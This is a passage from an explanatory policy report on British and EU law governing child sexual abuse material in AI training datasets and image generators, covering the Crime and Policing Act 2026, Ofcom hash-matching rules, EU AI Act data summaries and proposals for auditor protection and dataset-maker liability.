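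In the House of Lords, the government promised "rigorous conditions" for such testing, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). The defence is available only after the Secretary of State makes regulations. Parliament must approve these in draft, according to a government memorandum published by UK Parliament. The bill became law on April 29, 2026.

The defence would help model builders more than dataset makers. The amendment, as quoted by Parallel Parliament, defines testing as finding out whether a technology was made for creating prohibited material or "may be used to create, or facilitate the creation of," it. This describes a test of an image generator. An auditor might argue that a dataset facilitates the creation of images, but checking a dataset for existing CSAM is different from testing what it could be used to create. A researcher repeating Thiel's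 investigation in Britain would be unwise to rely on the defence.

Authorized testing could still help settle how far filtering the training data protects a model, which remains an open question after the LAION case. An authorized laboratory could compare Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1 directly instead of relying on harmless stand-ins.

Under section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, it is also an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a "CSA image-generator", meaning something made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. There are defences for crime prevention, the intelligence agencies and the communications regulator Ofcom, and for people who possessed or supplied a generator without knowing or having reason to suspect what it was. The section itself contains no defence for researchers, who would need the government's authorization.

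The offence covers programs, services and "information in electronic form", so it could cover a dataset assembled to train such a generator. It would not cover LAION-5B, because LAION made it for general research. The government says in its factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and targets offenders who specialize existing models. That would exclude the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 but include many of the models that offenders have built from it.

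In late July 2026, the government's legislation website still listed section 72 as not yet in force. A related offence for tools that make intimate images of people had taken effect on June 29. Unlike section 72, that offence gives developers a defence if they took all reasonable steps to prevent their tool from being used on people without consent.

Other British rules could reduce the problem indirectly. Ofcom has extended its hash-matching rules to more sites, including pornography services, according to the IWF's *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery*. If those sites remove known abuse images, later crawls will collect fewer of them. Such rules might have helped with NudeNet, whose images came partly from pornography sites. The law firm Osborne Clarke writes in *Online Safety* that the government could also extend duties for search and social media services to AI services,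 though a group that only publishes a dataset might still be exempt.

### What the EU AI Act asks about illegal content

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, including open-source ones, to publish a summary of their training data. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025. Providers of models already on the market at that point have until August 2027 to comply.

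In the European Commission's template for the summary, providers describe in general terms how they avoided or removed content that is illegal under EU law. The template's examples are blocklists, keywords and classifiers. Providers don't have to say how much illegal material they found, which hash lists they used or how often their classifiers are wrong. A company could complete this part truthfully by saying that it used an NSFW filter, even though such a filter cannot reliably recognize CSAM.

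The requirement applies to model providers, so a group that only publishes a dataset doesn't have to write a summary. It may face indirect pressure, because providers must name the large public datasets they used and might prefer ones whose makers can show that they checked for illegal images.

The summary would have changed little in the LAION-5B case. The developers of Stable Diffusion had already named the dataset and listed most of their filters in 2022, and Stanford still had to check the images to find the CSAM. The first versions might not even have been covered. The Commission's guidelines suggest that an image generator counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 computing operations. Stable Diffusion's model card reports 150,000 hours on a type of chip that can perform at most 3.12 × 10^14 operations per second:

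150,000 × 3,600 × 3.12 × 10^14 ≈ 1.7 × 10^23

Training usually runs well below a chip's maximum speed. At half speed, the total would be about 0.8 × 10^23, just under the threshold.

### Binding duties, protection for auditors and small teams

Child protection groups generally regard voluntary measures as insufficient. Thorn, which helped organize the voluntary commitments, expects some organizations to refuse to commit and others to break their promises or act too slowly. It notes that companies face no legal liability for ignoring voluntary guidelines and earn money from hosting popular models. It therefore considers legislation necessary.

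In October 2026, the IWF renewed its call for laws that require companies to build AI systems that people cannot use to produce CSAM, according to bdnews24.com's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026). The IWF's head of policy, Hannah Swirsky, said that building such systems was "incumbent on tech companies". The IWF has also urged the EU to act.

The IWF's standard, taken literally, would be very hard for an open image generator to meet. Users can retrain such a model, and Creţu and colleagues found that removing pictures of children from the training data gave open models no protection. The IWF may accept this difficulty, given the harm to children. But its proposal covers what a model can produce, so it would not by itself require dataset makers to check anything.

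Gupta wants to regulate dataset makers directly, through strict liability for releasing unvetted web-scale data. Publishers would be responsible for illegal content even if they did not know about it, so they could no longer avoid liability by not checking. This could also lead companies to keep their datasets secret, which would prevent outsiders from checking them. As a partial remedy, Gupta suggests cryptographic proofs that a model was not trained on known CSAM, which companies could give to auditors without revealing their data. Such proofs would not cover abuse images that nobody has reported.

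Researchers also worry that the people best placed to find such material risk prosecution or retaliation. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues ask AI companies to promise not to sue or ban people who test their systems in good faith. But a company's promise can't override criminal law, so the state would have to protect people who audit for CSAM.

There are good reasons to keep that protection narrow, since a general research exception could give offenders an excuse and each additional viewer can harm the people in the images again. But most of Thiel's work did not require anyone at Stanford to view the images. A law could allow approved auditors to compute and compare hashes, require them to report matches, and leave the viewing to organizations such as NCMEC and C3P. The British defence is a limited exception of this kind, though the government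 wrote it for models.

Groups that support open data worry that only large companies will be able to meet new requirements. In a 2023 paper on the AI Act, Creative Commons, EleutherAI, GitHub, Hugging Face, LAION and Open Future asked the EU for proportionate rules for open-source developers. The paper came out before the Stanford report and was not about CSAM, but the concern also applies to screening datasets for it. The IWF's free matching service is far too slow for a dataset of MONET's size, and Thorn acknowledges that hobbyists may find it harder than companies to get tools such as PhotoDNA.

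Thorn suggests that larger institutions screen datasets against hash lists, have them audited by an outside party, and then release them. Small teams could then build on these datasets without doing every check themselves. This would not help small teams that want to scrape the web themselves, but LAION and the University of Maryland team both obtained hash matching without being large companies. A legal duty to check for known CSAM would therefore be reasonable for small teams if they were guaranteed access to a matching service fast enough for their datasets.
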